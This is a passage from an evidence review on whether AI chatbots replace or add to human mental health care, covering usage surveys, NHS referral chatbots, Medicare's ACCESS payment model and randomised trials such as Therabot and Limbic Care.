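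That is probably the most direct evidence of substitution in a large random sample, but it covers all health care. Only 24% of these recent users had asked AI about mental health or emotional concerns, so many of the skipped visits may have been for physical problems. The 14% also depends on people's guesses about what they would have done, and it counts the visits that AI replaced without subtracting those it prompted. Twenty-two percent said AI had helped them identify health issues earlier, which may well have sent some of them to a doctor.

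West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) equates the 14% with about 14 million adults. But it puts the number of Americans who have used AI for health at 66 million, and 14% of that is only about 9 million, so the percentage is safer to use than the count. It also reports that 84% of recent users still saw a provider.

People's reasons for using AI suggest what they would have done without it. In the same survey, 14% of recent users turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, and 16% because they couldn't access a provider. Most of these people probably wouldn't have had a visit anyway, so AI didn't replace one. But some of the 27% who didn't want to pay could have gone. The 42% who wanted help outside normal business hours might have waited until morning and then gone, or not gone at all.

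Raynes and Maese report that 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. AI more often fills a gap in care for poorer users, while any effect on richer users' visits is more likely to come from preference or convenience.

KFF found similar reasons in its survey of early 2026. Among adults who had used AI for physical or mental health information, 19% gave the cost of a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, the figures were 29% and 38%. People also turn to social media for these reasons. In another KFF poll, 17% of people who used social media for health information gave cost or the lack of a regular provider as a major reason. Without chatbots, some people who can't get care would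 have turned to social media rather than to a therapist.

*AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) studied people's intentions to use either kind of help, in two groups with different demographics. Barriers to one made people more likely to intend to use the other, and affordability was central to whether they intended to see a therapist. This suggests that people weigh the two against each other, which is necessary for one to replace the other. Intentions are a weak guide to behaviour, though, since people who intend to see a therapist may never book an appointment.

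In a KFF survey, 42% of adults who had used AI for mental health information said they later followed up with a mental health professional. This group had only 234 people, so the margin of error is plus or minus 8 percentage points. The figure for physical health was 58%.

The 42% and 58% figures do not show whether AI leads people to care or keeps them away from it. A client who already sees a therapist every week and asks Gemini about panic attacks between sessions could truthfully say that she followed up. A man who looked up ways to sleep better before an exam had no need to see anyone. To interpret the 42%, we would need to know how many similar people see a professional after reading about their problem on an ordinary website.

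Young adults who use AI for mental health advice don't seem any less likely than other users to follow up with a professional. KFF also reports that 28% of adults under 30 had used AI for this, and 16% had used it and not followed up. That leaves about 12% who had used it and followed up, or 43% of young users, which is almost the same as the overall rate. The 16% is more than twice the share among people aged 50 and over, but young adults are also far more likely to use AI for this.

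KFF found that 7% of all adults, or nearly half of those who had used AI for mental health, had asked it to help them decide whether to seek professional care. The chatbot's answer could lead to a visit or prevent one, and KFF did not report how often each happened.

Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* reports a September 2025 survey in which 353 adults said whether they would still have anyone to confide in about their mental health without AI chatbots. Of these, 53% said they had a strong support network of friends and family, 22% said they routinely saw a mental health professional, and 17% said they had nobody. The remaining 8% said they did not use AI for this. Excluding that group, about 24% of users routinely saw a professional and 19% had nobody else.

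The 24% is probably too low, because people who had both friends and a therapist had to pick one answer. In the Syracuse survey, 27% of weekly AI users were seeing a professional at the time. Both surveys suggest that at least about a quarter of users combine AI with human care, so for them AI may be adding to visits rather than fully replacing them. They may still go less often than they would have without AI, but Verasight did not ask about that.

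For many users, AI may replace a talk with a friend. When the Syracuse team asked people to choose up to three sources they usually turn to with mental health concerns, 60% chose family and 58% chose friends, while only 19% chose generative AI tools and 6% chose mental health chatbots. At least 184 of the 638 weekly AI users chose neither kind of AI, so many people use it every week without considering it one of their main sources of help.

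**Patients who reach a clinic.** The German study *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* approached the question from the clinic's side. Diel, Weber and colleagues asked 812 adults at a university hospital's psychotherapy outpatient unit, between October 2025 and March 2026, whether they had ever consulted a chatbot about their mental health. 30.1% had. The rate was 27.3% among patients who had never had psychotherapy, 29.5% among those who had had it in the past and 31.6% among those currently in it. (The paper swaps the labels for users and non-users in the last two groups, but only this reading fits the overall rate.)

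The team interpreted the similar rates as a sign that people use chatbots both instead of therapy and alongside it. The rates show that many chatbot users still come to a clinic, but they are weak evidence about substitution, because the study included only people who had come to the clinic and missed those who had settled for ChatGPT instead. Of the 100 patients who wrote about their experiences, seven mentioned guidance from the chatbot towards support services, and one wrote that it had recommended treatment by an experienced physician.

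### Demand for therapists

If chatbots were replacing therapists on a large scale, therapists should eventually receive fewer enquiries. Some American therapists do report a drop, but the evidence is thin and has several possible explanations. In *Are therapy referrals down?*, written for other therapists, Caldwell (2025) notes that good national data are hard to find and offers three possible causes: large companies have filled the Psychology Today directory with profiles, people are turning to AI, and a weak economy may lead people to put off care because of the cost.

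ClearHealthCosts (2026) collected accounts from therapists who used to get clients through that directory. One therapist in California got as many as five contacts a month from it between August 2022 and late 2024, and has had no clients from it since. A psychologist with 28 years in practice also reported a steep fall in referrals from the directory, but said that many more people now find the practice through ChatGPT. In that case, people seem to be using AI in place of the directory to find a psychologist, rather than in place of seeing one. These few accounts can't show how common this is, but they do show that a fall in directory referrals is a poor measure of demand for therapy.

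Company results are mixed. BetterHelp, a large online therapy service owned by Teladoc Health, averaged 346,000 paying users in the second quarter of 2026, 11% fewer than a year earlier, and its revenue fell by 12%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Teladoc Health trims 2026 revenue forecast amid challenges with BetterHelp insurance shift* (2026). Teladoc attributes the decline to people increasingly wanting their insurance to pay for therapy, while BetterHelp built its business on clients who paid for themselves. BetterHelp's insurance users rose by more than 70% in a single quarter, and it could not add therapists fast enough to meet demand. Teladoc did not blame AI. AI could still have drawn away some of the clients who paid for themselves, but people leaving for chatbots would not normally create a shortage of insured appointments.

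Visits at LifeStance, an American company that employs therapists and psychiatric clinicians, rose by 17% to 2.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What LifeStance Health Group (LFST) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Wallace, 2026). The company had 11% more clinicians than a year earlier, and visits per clinician rose by about 5%. Together these increases account for the whole rise (1.11 × 1.05 is about 1.17).

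The LifeStance figures make a collapse in demand for therapy look unlikely, but they can't rule out substitution. Where therapists are scarce, the number of visits depends as much on the supply of therapists as on how many people want one. If a client leaves for ChatGPT and someone from the waiting list takes her slot, the number of visits stays the same. LifeStance's visits might also have grown by more than 17% without chatbots. Demand data would show substitution clearly only if it were large enough to empty the waiting lists.

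### How a study could measure the effect

Ueda and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time. Unlike a single survey, such a study could record who was in therapy before they started using AI and track what happened next. It would show whether the heavy users in the Syracuse sample stopped seeing their therapists before or after their use became heavy. But it could not fully explain why they stopped, because people who take up AI differ from those who don't. They may be getting worse or already be unhappy with their therapist.

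Random assignment solves that problem. Researchers can't stop a control group from using ChatGPT, but they can encourage only one group to use AI, for example with a free subscription and a short lesson. They would then count everyone's visits for a year from insurance claims or medical records, rather than rely on participants' memories.

Suppose 60% of the encouraged group use AI for support, compared with 20% of the control group, and the encouraged group averages 3.8 visits a year against 4.0. The encouragement changed the behaviour of 40% of people, and those people have to account for the whole difference of 0.2 visits. The effect per additional user is therefore:

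(3.8 − 4.0) ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = −0.5 visits a year

This calculation assumes that the encouragement affects visits only by getting people to use AI. A lesson that also told people how to find a therapist would violate this assumption, because it could affect visits directly. The result applies to people who use AI because they were encouraged to, who may differ from those who found it on their own.

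Such a trial would have to be large. Most people have no visits in a year and a few have fifty, so averages vary a lot by chance. If the standard deviation were 8 visits, researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 visits. Most university teams could not run a trial that large, but an insurer or a health system could.

An insurer could also introduce a therapy chatbot in some regions before others. If visits per member fell from 4.0 to 3.7 where the chatbot was available and from 4.0 to 3.9 where it was not, the estimated effect would be −0.2 visits per member. This estimate is valid only if visits in the two sets of regions would otherwise have followed the same trend. It would also apply only to that chatbot. ChatGPT, which most people use, can't be tested this way because it became available everywhere at once.

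Researchers could also study what happens when an app closes. When Woebot closed in June 2025, its users lost it for reasons unrelated to their health. If their visits to professionals then rose compared with those of people whose app stayed open, Woebot had probably been replacing some visits. If their visits fell, it may have been leading some users to seek care. Researchers would need permission to link the app's user list to medical records, and the result would understate the effect if many users moved to ChatGPT.

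Insurance claims miss sessions people pay for themselves. A client who moves from paying BetterHelp out of pocket to seeing an insured therapist would appear to have started therapy, even though she was already in it. A good study would therefore ask people about private sessions. It would also separate people who were current clients, former clients, or had never had care on the day they joined the study, because visits could fall in one group and rise in another, leaving an average effect of zero. It would also track symptoms, because half a visit less per year matters far more if people are getting worse than if they are recovering just as well.

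## How health systems and insurers move patients to AI services

Most people who use AI for support find it on their own. Health services and insurers can also offer it to patients on the web page where they ask for help, while they are on a waiting list, between therapy sessions, or over the phone as the therapist. In most of these arrangements, a human still treats the patient. The exception is therapy conducted by AI, which Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began to pay for in 2026.

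### Self-referral and intake

NHS Talking Therapies, the English health service's programme for anxiety and depression, lets people refer themselves without seeing a doctor first. Sin (2024), in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, puts the share of self-referrals at 70% in 2021. Many services now offer a chatbot for this, most often Limbic Access, made by the company Limbic. NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) reports that about 40% of Talking Therapies services use it, at £4.20 to £6.59 per referral. (NICE is the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use.)

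The chatbot opens on the service's website. It checks the person's age and location, directs ineligible people elsewhere, and collects the details needed for a referral. It then offers optional questions about symptoms, including the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire. About 97% of patients answer them. The answers go into the patient's record, where a clinician reads them before assessing the patient and deciding on treatment.

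In a 2024 Nature Medicine paper, Limbic's researchers studied whether the chatbot brings in more patients. They compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 that used an ordinary online form, according to an independent review, The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* They matched the groups on earlier referral numbers, recovery rates and waiting times, and looked at the three months before and after each launch.

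Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 at the services with the chatbot and from 30,425 to 32,240 at the others. The published increases are 15% and 6%, but the increase at the chatbot services works out to 17.5% from these counts. The 15% figure may come from dividing the extra 5,380 referrals by the later total instead of the earlier one. If the chatbot services had grown only as fast as the others, they would have had about 3,500 fewer referrals.

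Referrals rose most among groups that often miss out on therapy. Where the chatbot was available, referrals rose by 40% among Black patients and 39% among Asian patients, compared with 4% and 8% elsewhere. Among non-binary people they rose by 179%, compared with a 5% fall elsewhere, though these percentages are probably based on small numbers. Non-binary patients were more likely than others to say they liked that no human was involved. But as Sin points out, web forms don't involve a human either, so this can't fully explain the increase.

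More referrals don't necessarily mean more treatment. Waits did not lengthen and the number of assessments did not fall, which is encouraging, but three months is a short period. In other data from services that use the chatbot, patients waited around 75 days for a first treatment session. At that pace, many patients who referred themselves late in the study would not have started treatment before it ended. Sin warns that the chatbot may only move the bottleneck to a later stage of care. If the extra patients did reach a therapist, the chatbot increased visits to professionals.

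*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) compared 21,568 patients who came through the chatbot with 43,294 who came by phone, web form or a doctor's referral. All were patients of one NHS provider, Everyturn, and most of the researchers worked for Limbic. Clinical assessments averaged 41.6 minutes for chatbot patients and 54.4 minutes for the rest. If the chatbot caused the whole difference, it saved clinicians about 4,600 hours in ten months.

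The chatbot probably didn't cause all of the difference. The chatbot patients had somewhat milder problems, and Everyturn used their answers to book shorter appointments for simpler cases. The researchers adjusted for severity, but they had no demographic data on the other patients.

The recovery figures are another reason for caution. Among patients who used the chatbot, 58% recovered, compared with 27.4% of other patients, a gap that seems too large for an intake form alone to explain. Chatbot patients who skipped the symptom questions recovered at a rate of 46.9%, even though their clinicians had no extra information. That group was small (153 people finished treatment), but its result suggests that much of the gap comes from which patients choose to use a chatbot.

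NICE reviewed this evidence in July 2025 and found it limited and mostly linked to the companies. It allowed the NHS to use Limbic Access and a similar chatbot from Wysa for three years while the companies collect more evidence. NICE's experts expected clinicians to use the time saved to talk with patients in more depth rather than to offer more appointments, so the chatbots may well improve assessments but wouldn't shorten waiting times.

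In the United States, Limbic also sells a voice agent that answers calls to mental health clinics. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic launches voice AI agent to help behavioral health orgs* quotes the company's pitch that the agent is always available and costs a fraction of what staff cost.

### While patients wait

Rollwage and colleagues report that 31% of referrals to Talking Therapies in 2021–22 dropped out before treatment began. Services can offer patients an app while they wait. Imperial College London's *Can an app improve NHS mental health support?* describes a plan to give Wysa to randomly chosen patients at a London NHS trust when they were referred. The app would offer self-help exercises and track anxiety and depression. The scores would go straight into the patient's record so that staff could see who was getting worse and move them up the waiting list.

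A patient who feels supported by the app may stay on the waiting list until her first session, or she may decide the app is enough and give up her place. A service that reports a shorter waiting list after introducing an app should therefore also report how the people who left the list are doing.

### Between sessions

CBT depends on practice between sessions, which patients often skip. Limbic Care, an app built on a language model, takes patients through exercises in conversation rather than on a worksheet. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) studied 244 NHS patients in online group CBT. Clinicians ran the groups and assigned the exercises, and patients chose to do them either in the app or on worksheets.

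The 150 patients who chose the app attended between one and two more sessions on average than the 94 who used worksheets. Their dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower, and their recovery rate was 25 points higher. The AI appears to have complemented human care, since app users saw more of their therapists.

However, more motivated patients are more likely both to download an app and to keep attending therapy. Clinicians offered the app in the first session, so a patient who had already lost interest would probably end up in the worksheet group and count as a dropout there. Habicht and colleagues, most of whom work for Limbic, also found that patients who did more exercises in the app attended more sessions, but people who stay in therapy longer have more time to do exercises.

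Use of the app fell quickly, even though a clinician assigned the exercises. Of the people who chose it, 79% did exercises in the first week, 42% in the fourth and 19% in the sixth.

The British charity Future Care Capital reports that the health insurer Vitality planned to offer the app Wysa to its wider membership after a pilot, hoping to improve members' health and reduce its own costs. The pilot had no control group. When an insurer offers an app directly to its members, they have no therapist to remind them to use it, and an app they rarely open can't replace many visits or save much money.

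### How Medicare's ACCESS model pays for results

Medicare usually pays for specific services or devices. On 5 July 2026, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began ACCESS, a ten-year test of a different payment method described in its *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. An organisation receives a fixed amount to manage a patient's condition for a year, and must show that patients improved to keep all of it. The conditions include depression and anxiety. Patients can join directly or through their doctor, and they keep their normal Medicare benefits.

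CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets small payments for mental health care, at most $180 per patient for the first year and $90 for a follow-on year. Of the $180, Medicare pays $144 and the patient owes $36, which the organisation may waive for all its patients. Medicare pays no more than $72 during the year and withholds the other $72 until the results are known.

An organisation earns the full amount only if at least half of its patients meet their targets. A PHQ-9 score that starts at 10 or more must fall by 5 points, and a GAD-7 score that starts at 10 or more must fall by 4. A score that starts below 10 on either scale must end below 10. A patient must meet both targets to count as a success, and patients lost to follow-up count as failures.

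A woman who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 16 and a GAD-7 score of 8 and finishes with 11 and 8 counts as a success for payment purposes. The NHS would still class her as clinically depressed and would require a 6-point drop before calling the change reliable. The organisation can also submit her final scores about six months into the year and keep the credit if she gets worse afterwards.

A therapist who bills by the session earns more when a patient comes more often, but under ACCESS each extra session is a cost. Suppose a clinician's time costs $60 an hour and a patient needs twelve 20-minute calls. If she makes the calls herself, her four hours cost $240, but Medicare pays at most $144 for that patient. If AI makes the calls and she spends five minutes reviewing each one, her time costs $60, which leaves at most $84 for the software and everything else.

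Organisations also have a financial reason to limit supervision, because each additional minute of review comes out of the same $144. Cutting review would lose an organisation money only if patients then improved less or left.

Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that using new technology to lower costs is almost built into the ACCESS payment rate (*Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*). Providers that rely on human staff see the same rate as a problem. Anh Kremer, an executive at a Minnesota mental health provider, liked the idea of ACCESS until she saw the rates, and her words give Becker's Behavioral Health's article its title, *‘The economics just don’t work’*. Organisations that join also give up ordinary Medicare billing for the patients they enrol.

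Paying for improvement can reward ineffective treatment, because some patients would have improved anyway. Robert Trestman, a psychiatrist who chairs an American Psychiatric Association council, made this point in *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services to Launch Landmark ACCESS Program* (Rebernik, 2026). CMS plans to randomly assign about 10% of first-year patients to a control group, which should show whether ACCESS works overall. But around 150 organisations had joined by launch, each with its own technology, and Trestman doubts there will be enough data to judge any one of them.

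### Limbic's phone therapy for Medicare patients

In August 2026, Limbic announced a service called Unpacked, which it planned to launch on the 27th. An AI voice agent delivers CBT to Medicare patients with depression or anxiety in scheduled 20-minute phone calls. The calls work on a landline, so patients don't need a smartphone or internet access. Limbic waives patients' share of the cost. The FDA has not authorised the product but allows its use under a pilot called TEMPO.

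Licensed clinicians employed by Limbic supervise each patient. According to the company's announcement in City AM, they review the patient's progress and the content of sessions, receive real-time safety alerts, and can change the treatment or take it over. If a patient is at immediate risk, the clinician follows an emergency protocol. The AI conducts the sessions between these contacts. The announcement doesn't give the number of patients per clinician, which would help show how closely clinicians can read the sessions.

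Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) reports that Unpacked excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail people over 80. These exclusions are sensible for a new product, but they leave the most difficult patients to human therapists, so the service can take over only part of the therapists' work.

Limbic's *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO* offers to search the insurance claims of doctors' groups for patients suited to Unpacked and enrol them "in your physician's name", with the doctor's approval and a period in which patients can opt out. The group pays nothing, and its doctors can bill Medicare about $30 for reviewing an update on a patient, up to roughly $100 a year.

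An invitation that seems to come from a patient's own doctor is more persuasive than an advertisement. Some of the patients it reaches will have had no treatment, while others might have asked the same doctor for a therapist. CMS requires organisations that use a TEMPO product to tell patients that it is part of an FDA pilot and then get their consent, so an opt-out period alone is not enough.

### Billing codes and the cost of going elsewhere

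Medicare also pays for digital treatment outside ACCESS. Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025), a law firm's briefing, notes that CMS had recently created billing codes and rates for it. Two of the codes, G0552 and G0553, cover the supply of a digital device and monthly treatment. Medicare pays providers who use these codes for supplying the treatment, but it pays ACCESS organisations in full only if enough patients improve.

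Under ACCESS, CMS also treats services billed under these codes as substitutes for the care the organisation provides. If too many of its patients receive such services from other Medicare providers for the same condition, CMS cuts the organisation's payment. The substitutes also include psychiatric diagnostic evaluations, which often come at the start of care with a new psychiatrist or therapist.

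CMS presumably wants to avoid paying twice, but the rule gives a company like Limbic a financial reason not to encourage patients to start seeing someone else. Ordinary therapy sessions are not on the list, so patients who already have a therapist can keep seeing them without costing the company anything.

### Scarce staff or a lesser service

One argument for these services is the shortage of therapists. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites a federal projection that the United States will be short of nearly 99,800 psychologists and 43,800 psychiatrists by 2038. Limbic says that 73% of providers across Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) can't take new patients. For someone who would otherwise wait indefinitely, a supervised phone call is probably better than nothing. Trestman has doubts about ACCESS, but he thinks tools for practising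 CBT could let patients manage with fewer therapy sessions.

The opposing worry is that people with money will keep seeing therapists while everyone else gets software. Price pushes in that direction, because Unpacked is free to the patient and a therapist usually isn't. In the West Health-Gallup survey, poorer users were far more likely than richer ones to have turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, so a free service will probably appeal to them most. Trestman objects that ACCESS skips the validation stage and makes patients "beta testers", often without their realising it.

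There is little evidence so far of either outcome. The best evidence that AI widens access comes from the NHS chatbot, which sends people to human therapists and not to a lesser treatment. But Sin notes that online self-referral misses many of the most marginalised people, such as those who lack the skills or means to use the internet. Unpacked's use of ordinary phones may help reach them.

ACCESS is open to patients in traditional Medicare whatever their income, so its rules don't reserve AI for the poor. It could have that effect in practice, depending on who enrols and whether they can still get a therapist when they want one. CMS plans to publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were. Assessing this effect would also require figures on patients' incomes and on how many of them also saw a human therapist.

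## What controlled trials show about symptoms

After a few weeks with a therapy chatbot, people with symptoms of depression tend to improve somewhat more than similar people still waiting to use one. Therapy chatbots have shown no clear advantage over a CBT workbook or ordinary ChatGPT, though few trials have made those comparisons. Results for anxiety are less consistent, and few studies have followed users for longer than three months.

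### Therabot

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that a Dartmouth College research group has been developing since 2019. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) calls it the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, NEJM AI, March 2025) reports the trial, which recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, and some had more than one.

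The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks. For the next four weeks it sent no prompts, but people could keep using it.

The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after four weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by an average of 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waitlist, a difference of 3.5 points. After eight weeks, the average falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points, a difference of 3.7.

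The published effect sizes are large. Campbell's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* lists a d of 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorder risk. They are smaller if we calculate them from the changes in scores. For depression, the changes in PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the 3.5-point difference gives an effect size a little under 0.6. The published figures probably rest on a different standard deviation or a statistical model, so the difference in points is a safer guide to how much better people felt.

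Participants sent Therabot an average of 260 messages over 24 days and spent about six hours with it. Only seven people left the trial. Participants rated their alliance with the chatbot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist.

Staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times because of a safety concern and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. That is about one intervention for every thousand messages from users, or about one for every four users. At the same rate, a service with a million users would need more than 250,000 interventions in eight weeks. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under close human supervision, and its results may not carry over to an unsupervised one.

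The trial had other limitations. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, and the researchers were testing a chatbot they had built. About 60% of participants had a university degree. For about 27%, Therabot was an addition to treatment they were already receiving.

Therabot's effect on depression was slightly larger at eight weeks than at four, which Campbell suggests means the benefit lasted after treatment ended. But only the prompts had ended, and people could still talk to Therabot whenever they wanted, so the trial can't show what happens when people stop using it.

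### Why the 51% figure overstates the benefit

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reported an average 51% reduction in symptoms among people with depression. This is the trial's most widely quoted result, but it measures the change within the Therabot group, some of which would have happened without Therabot.

We can estimate how much from the waitlist group. If a fall of 7.93 points was 51%, the average score at the start was about 15.5. The waitlist group's fall of 4.22 points was then about 27%, assuming that both groups started at the same level:

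| After eight weeks | Fall in PHQ-9 score | Share of starting score |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot group | 7.93 points | 51% |
| Waitlist group | 4.22 points | 27% |
| Difference | 3.71 points | 24% |

The best estimate of Therabot's effect is therefore a reduction of about 24%, less than half the headline figure. The reductions of 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image have the same problem.

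Dartmouth also quotes the senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, who compared the results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial had no group that saw a therapist, so he was comparing it with other studies. Campbell makes a similar comparison with antidepressants, which have an effect size of about 0.31. But antidepressant trials usually compare the drug with a placebo pill, and people who take a placebo expect to get better, which people on a waitlist have less reason to do. Therabot's d of 0.85 against a waitlist therefore doesn't show that it works better than a drug.

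Studies without a control group, such as Hull and colleagues' study of Ash, can provide only the data for the first row of the table. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tested an early prototype from the American company Spring Health on 125 people for two weeks, also without a control group. The researchers paid participants to use it for about an hour a week. Pilots like this are a sensible way to find out what users like and dislike before a larger trial.

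### Limbic Care against a workbook

Limbic Care, the app that some NHS patients use between therapy sessions, has also been tested without a therapist in a randomised trial. A team led by Limbic recruited 540 US adults online in June 2024 for the trial, reported in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026). The participants had symptoms of anxiety or depression and were not in therapy. For six weeks, 322 of them had the app and 218 had a digital CBT workbook.

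The workbook was a demanding comparison for the app because both groups got the same lessons and exercises, in courses on worry, low mood or sleep. One group worked through them in conversation with the app, and the other read them on a page with blank boxes to fill in. A difference in results would therefore reflect what the AI added to the CBT material.

The AI increased engagement. On average, people opened the app 9.6 times and the workbook 3.9 times. They spent 61 minutes with the app and 16 minutes with the workbook, but the researchers couldn't track paper use by the 21 people who had printed the workbook. By the sixth week, app use had fallen to about five minutes a week, and workbook use had almost stopped.

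Symptoms fell by about the same amount in both groups. PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook. Scores on the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire fell by 2.46 points with the app and 3.13 with the workbook, a difference that was not statistically significant. The workbook group had started about a point higher on anxiety, so it had more room to improve.

A small sample is unlikely to explain the result. The team designed the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 points on the GAD-7, and 83% of participants in each group completed the final survey. In a later analysis, the results were about six times as likely if the app and workbook worked equally well as if they didn't.

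This trial also shows how misleading a change within one group can be. Limbic could truthfully say that depression scores fell by 27% among people who used its app, but they also fell by 25% among people who got a PDF.

The trial had no untreated group, so it is less clear whether both treatments worked or neither did. McFadyen's team argues that the improvements were larger than those usually seen on waitlists. But depression scores on the Therabot waitlist fell by 2.63 points in only four weeks, almost exactly as much as in both Limbic groups. This comparison is rough, because the Therabot participants started out more depressed and had further to fall, but it does weaken the argument.

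McFadyen and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with either the app or the workbook improved faster. The exercises may have helped, or people who were starting to feel better may have had more energy to do them.

Similarly, app users who did more "guided sessions", in which the AI explores a problem and then picks an exercise for it, had larger falls in anxiety. Fewer than a third of app users completed one. Because users chose whether to do these sessions, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, the researchers rightly treat this result as an idea to test in another trial.

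In the NHS study of the same app, patients who chose the app recovered far more often than those who chose worksheets. No such gap appeared in this trial, which assigned the app at random. The NHS patients also had a therapist, but self-selection now looks like a more likely explanation for much of that gap.

Using the app doesn't seem to have put participants off seeing a therapist, at least in their intentions. By the end of the trial, both groups rated themselves as more likely to see one in the next three months than they had at the start, and the increase was about the same in each.

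### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

Most people who turn to AI for support use a general-purpose chatbot, so it matters whether a purpose-built one works any better. Kuta, Novak and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026), compared the two directly. They assigned 147 adults from English-speaking countries to one of three groups for three weeks:

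- 44 people had nine sessions with ChatMind, a chatbot built for solution-focused therapy, a short treatment in which the client sets a goal and looks for small steps towards it.
- 60 people had nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them.
- 43 people only answered the questionnaires, and got access to ChatMind afterwards.

Depression scores improved by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than in the group without a chatbot (d = 0.47), and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (d = 0.44). Both differences were statistically significant, but Kuta and colleagues note that they are smaller than the roughly 3.3 points researchers consider clinically important. Anxiety, wellbeing and a second measure of depression did not improve significantly with either chatbot.

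The difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT was only 0.19 points on the PHQ-9, but the trial was too small to show that they work equally well. The researchers had calculated that 16 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a d of 1.24, which is larger than Therabot's effect against a waitlist. Two chatbots would probably differ by far less than that. The researchers would have needed about 390 people per group to have the same chance of detecting a d of 0.2.

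The confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a d of 0.46 in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's. The trial therefore cannot rule out that ChatMind is moderately better or moderately worse than ChatGPT.

Only 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, and people with a positive attitude to AI were more likely to do so. In the ChatMind group, 39% started all nine sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group. The researchers suggest that ChatMind's structure and the promo code it required may have discouraged some participants. A therapy app can lose any benefit of its design if people find ChatGPT easier to use.

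European and university grants paid for the study. The lead researcher had helped develop ChatMind and had worked for the company that owns it, but colleagues with no ties to the company analysed the data. Any bias from this conflict of interest would more likely have favoured ChatMind, so the lack of a clear advantage for it is more believable.

### Two larger trials from 2026

The largest of these trials involved 995 university students aged 18 to 35 who reported emotional distress. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that researchers randomly assigned them to 12 weeks with Kai, an AI conversation platform, to face-to-face group therapy, or to a waitlist. Students who used Kai improved modestly more than the waitlist group in anxiety, depression, life satisfaction and wellbeing. They also did better than the therapy group on all but depression.

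The advantages in anxiety, life satisfaction and wellbeing lasted three months, which is unusual for a chatbot, but by then about 35% of each group had dropped out. Equal dropout rates can still bias the results if different kinds of people left each group. For example, Kai would look more effective than it was if students who didn't benefit from it stopped answering surveys, while students on the waitlist left because they felt better and lost interest.

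Kai did not reduce symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The researchers thought it would be most useful alongside other care or as early support.

A second trial, which lasted a year, found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study of 400 Americans from racial and ethnic minority groups who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got a generative chatbot for maternal health, and the other half got a children's book every month. At the end of the year, depression scores (PHQ-9) were 0.23 points lower in the chatbot group and anxiety scores (GAD-7) were 0.10 points higher, but neither difference was significant. The confidence interval for depression makes an average benefit of much more than one point unlikely.

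This is weaker evidence against therapy chatbots than the headline suggests, because the chatbot was for maternal health in general. Participants did not need symptoms of depression or anxiety to join, so many may have had little to improve. The trial is also useful because it measured visits. The chatbot made no significant difference to emergency department visits or postpartum checkups, so there was no sign that it replaced this care or led people to it.

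Among parents given the chatbot, those who used it more had higher anxiety scores. Anxious parents may have had more questions, or the chatbot's answers may have given parents more to worry about. Yesil notes that the trial's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

| Trial | People | Comparison | Length | Extra fall in PHQ-9 with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues (Therabot) | 210 | Waitlist | 8 weeks | 3.7 points, among people with depression |
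| Kuta and colleagues (ChatMind) | 147 in three groups | No chatbot | 3 weeks | 2.7 points |
| Kuta and colleagues (ChatMind) | Same trial | ChatGPT | 3 weeks | 0.2 points, not significant |
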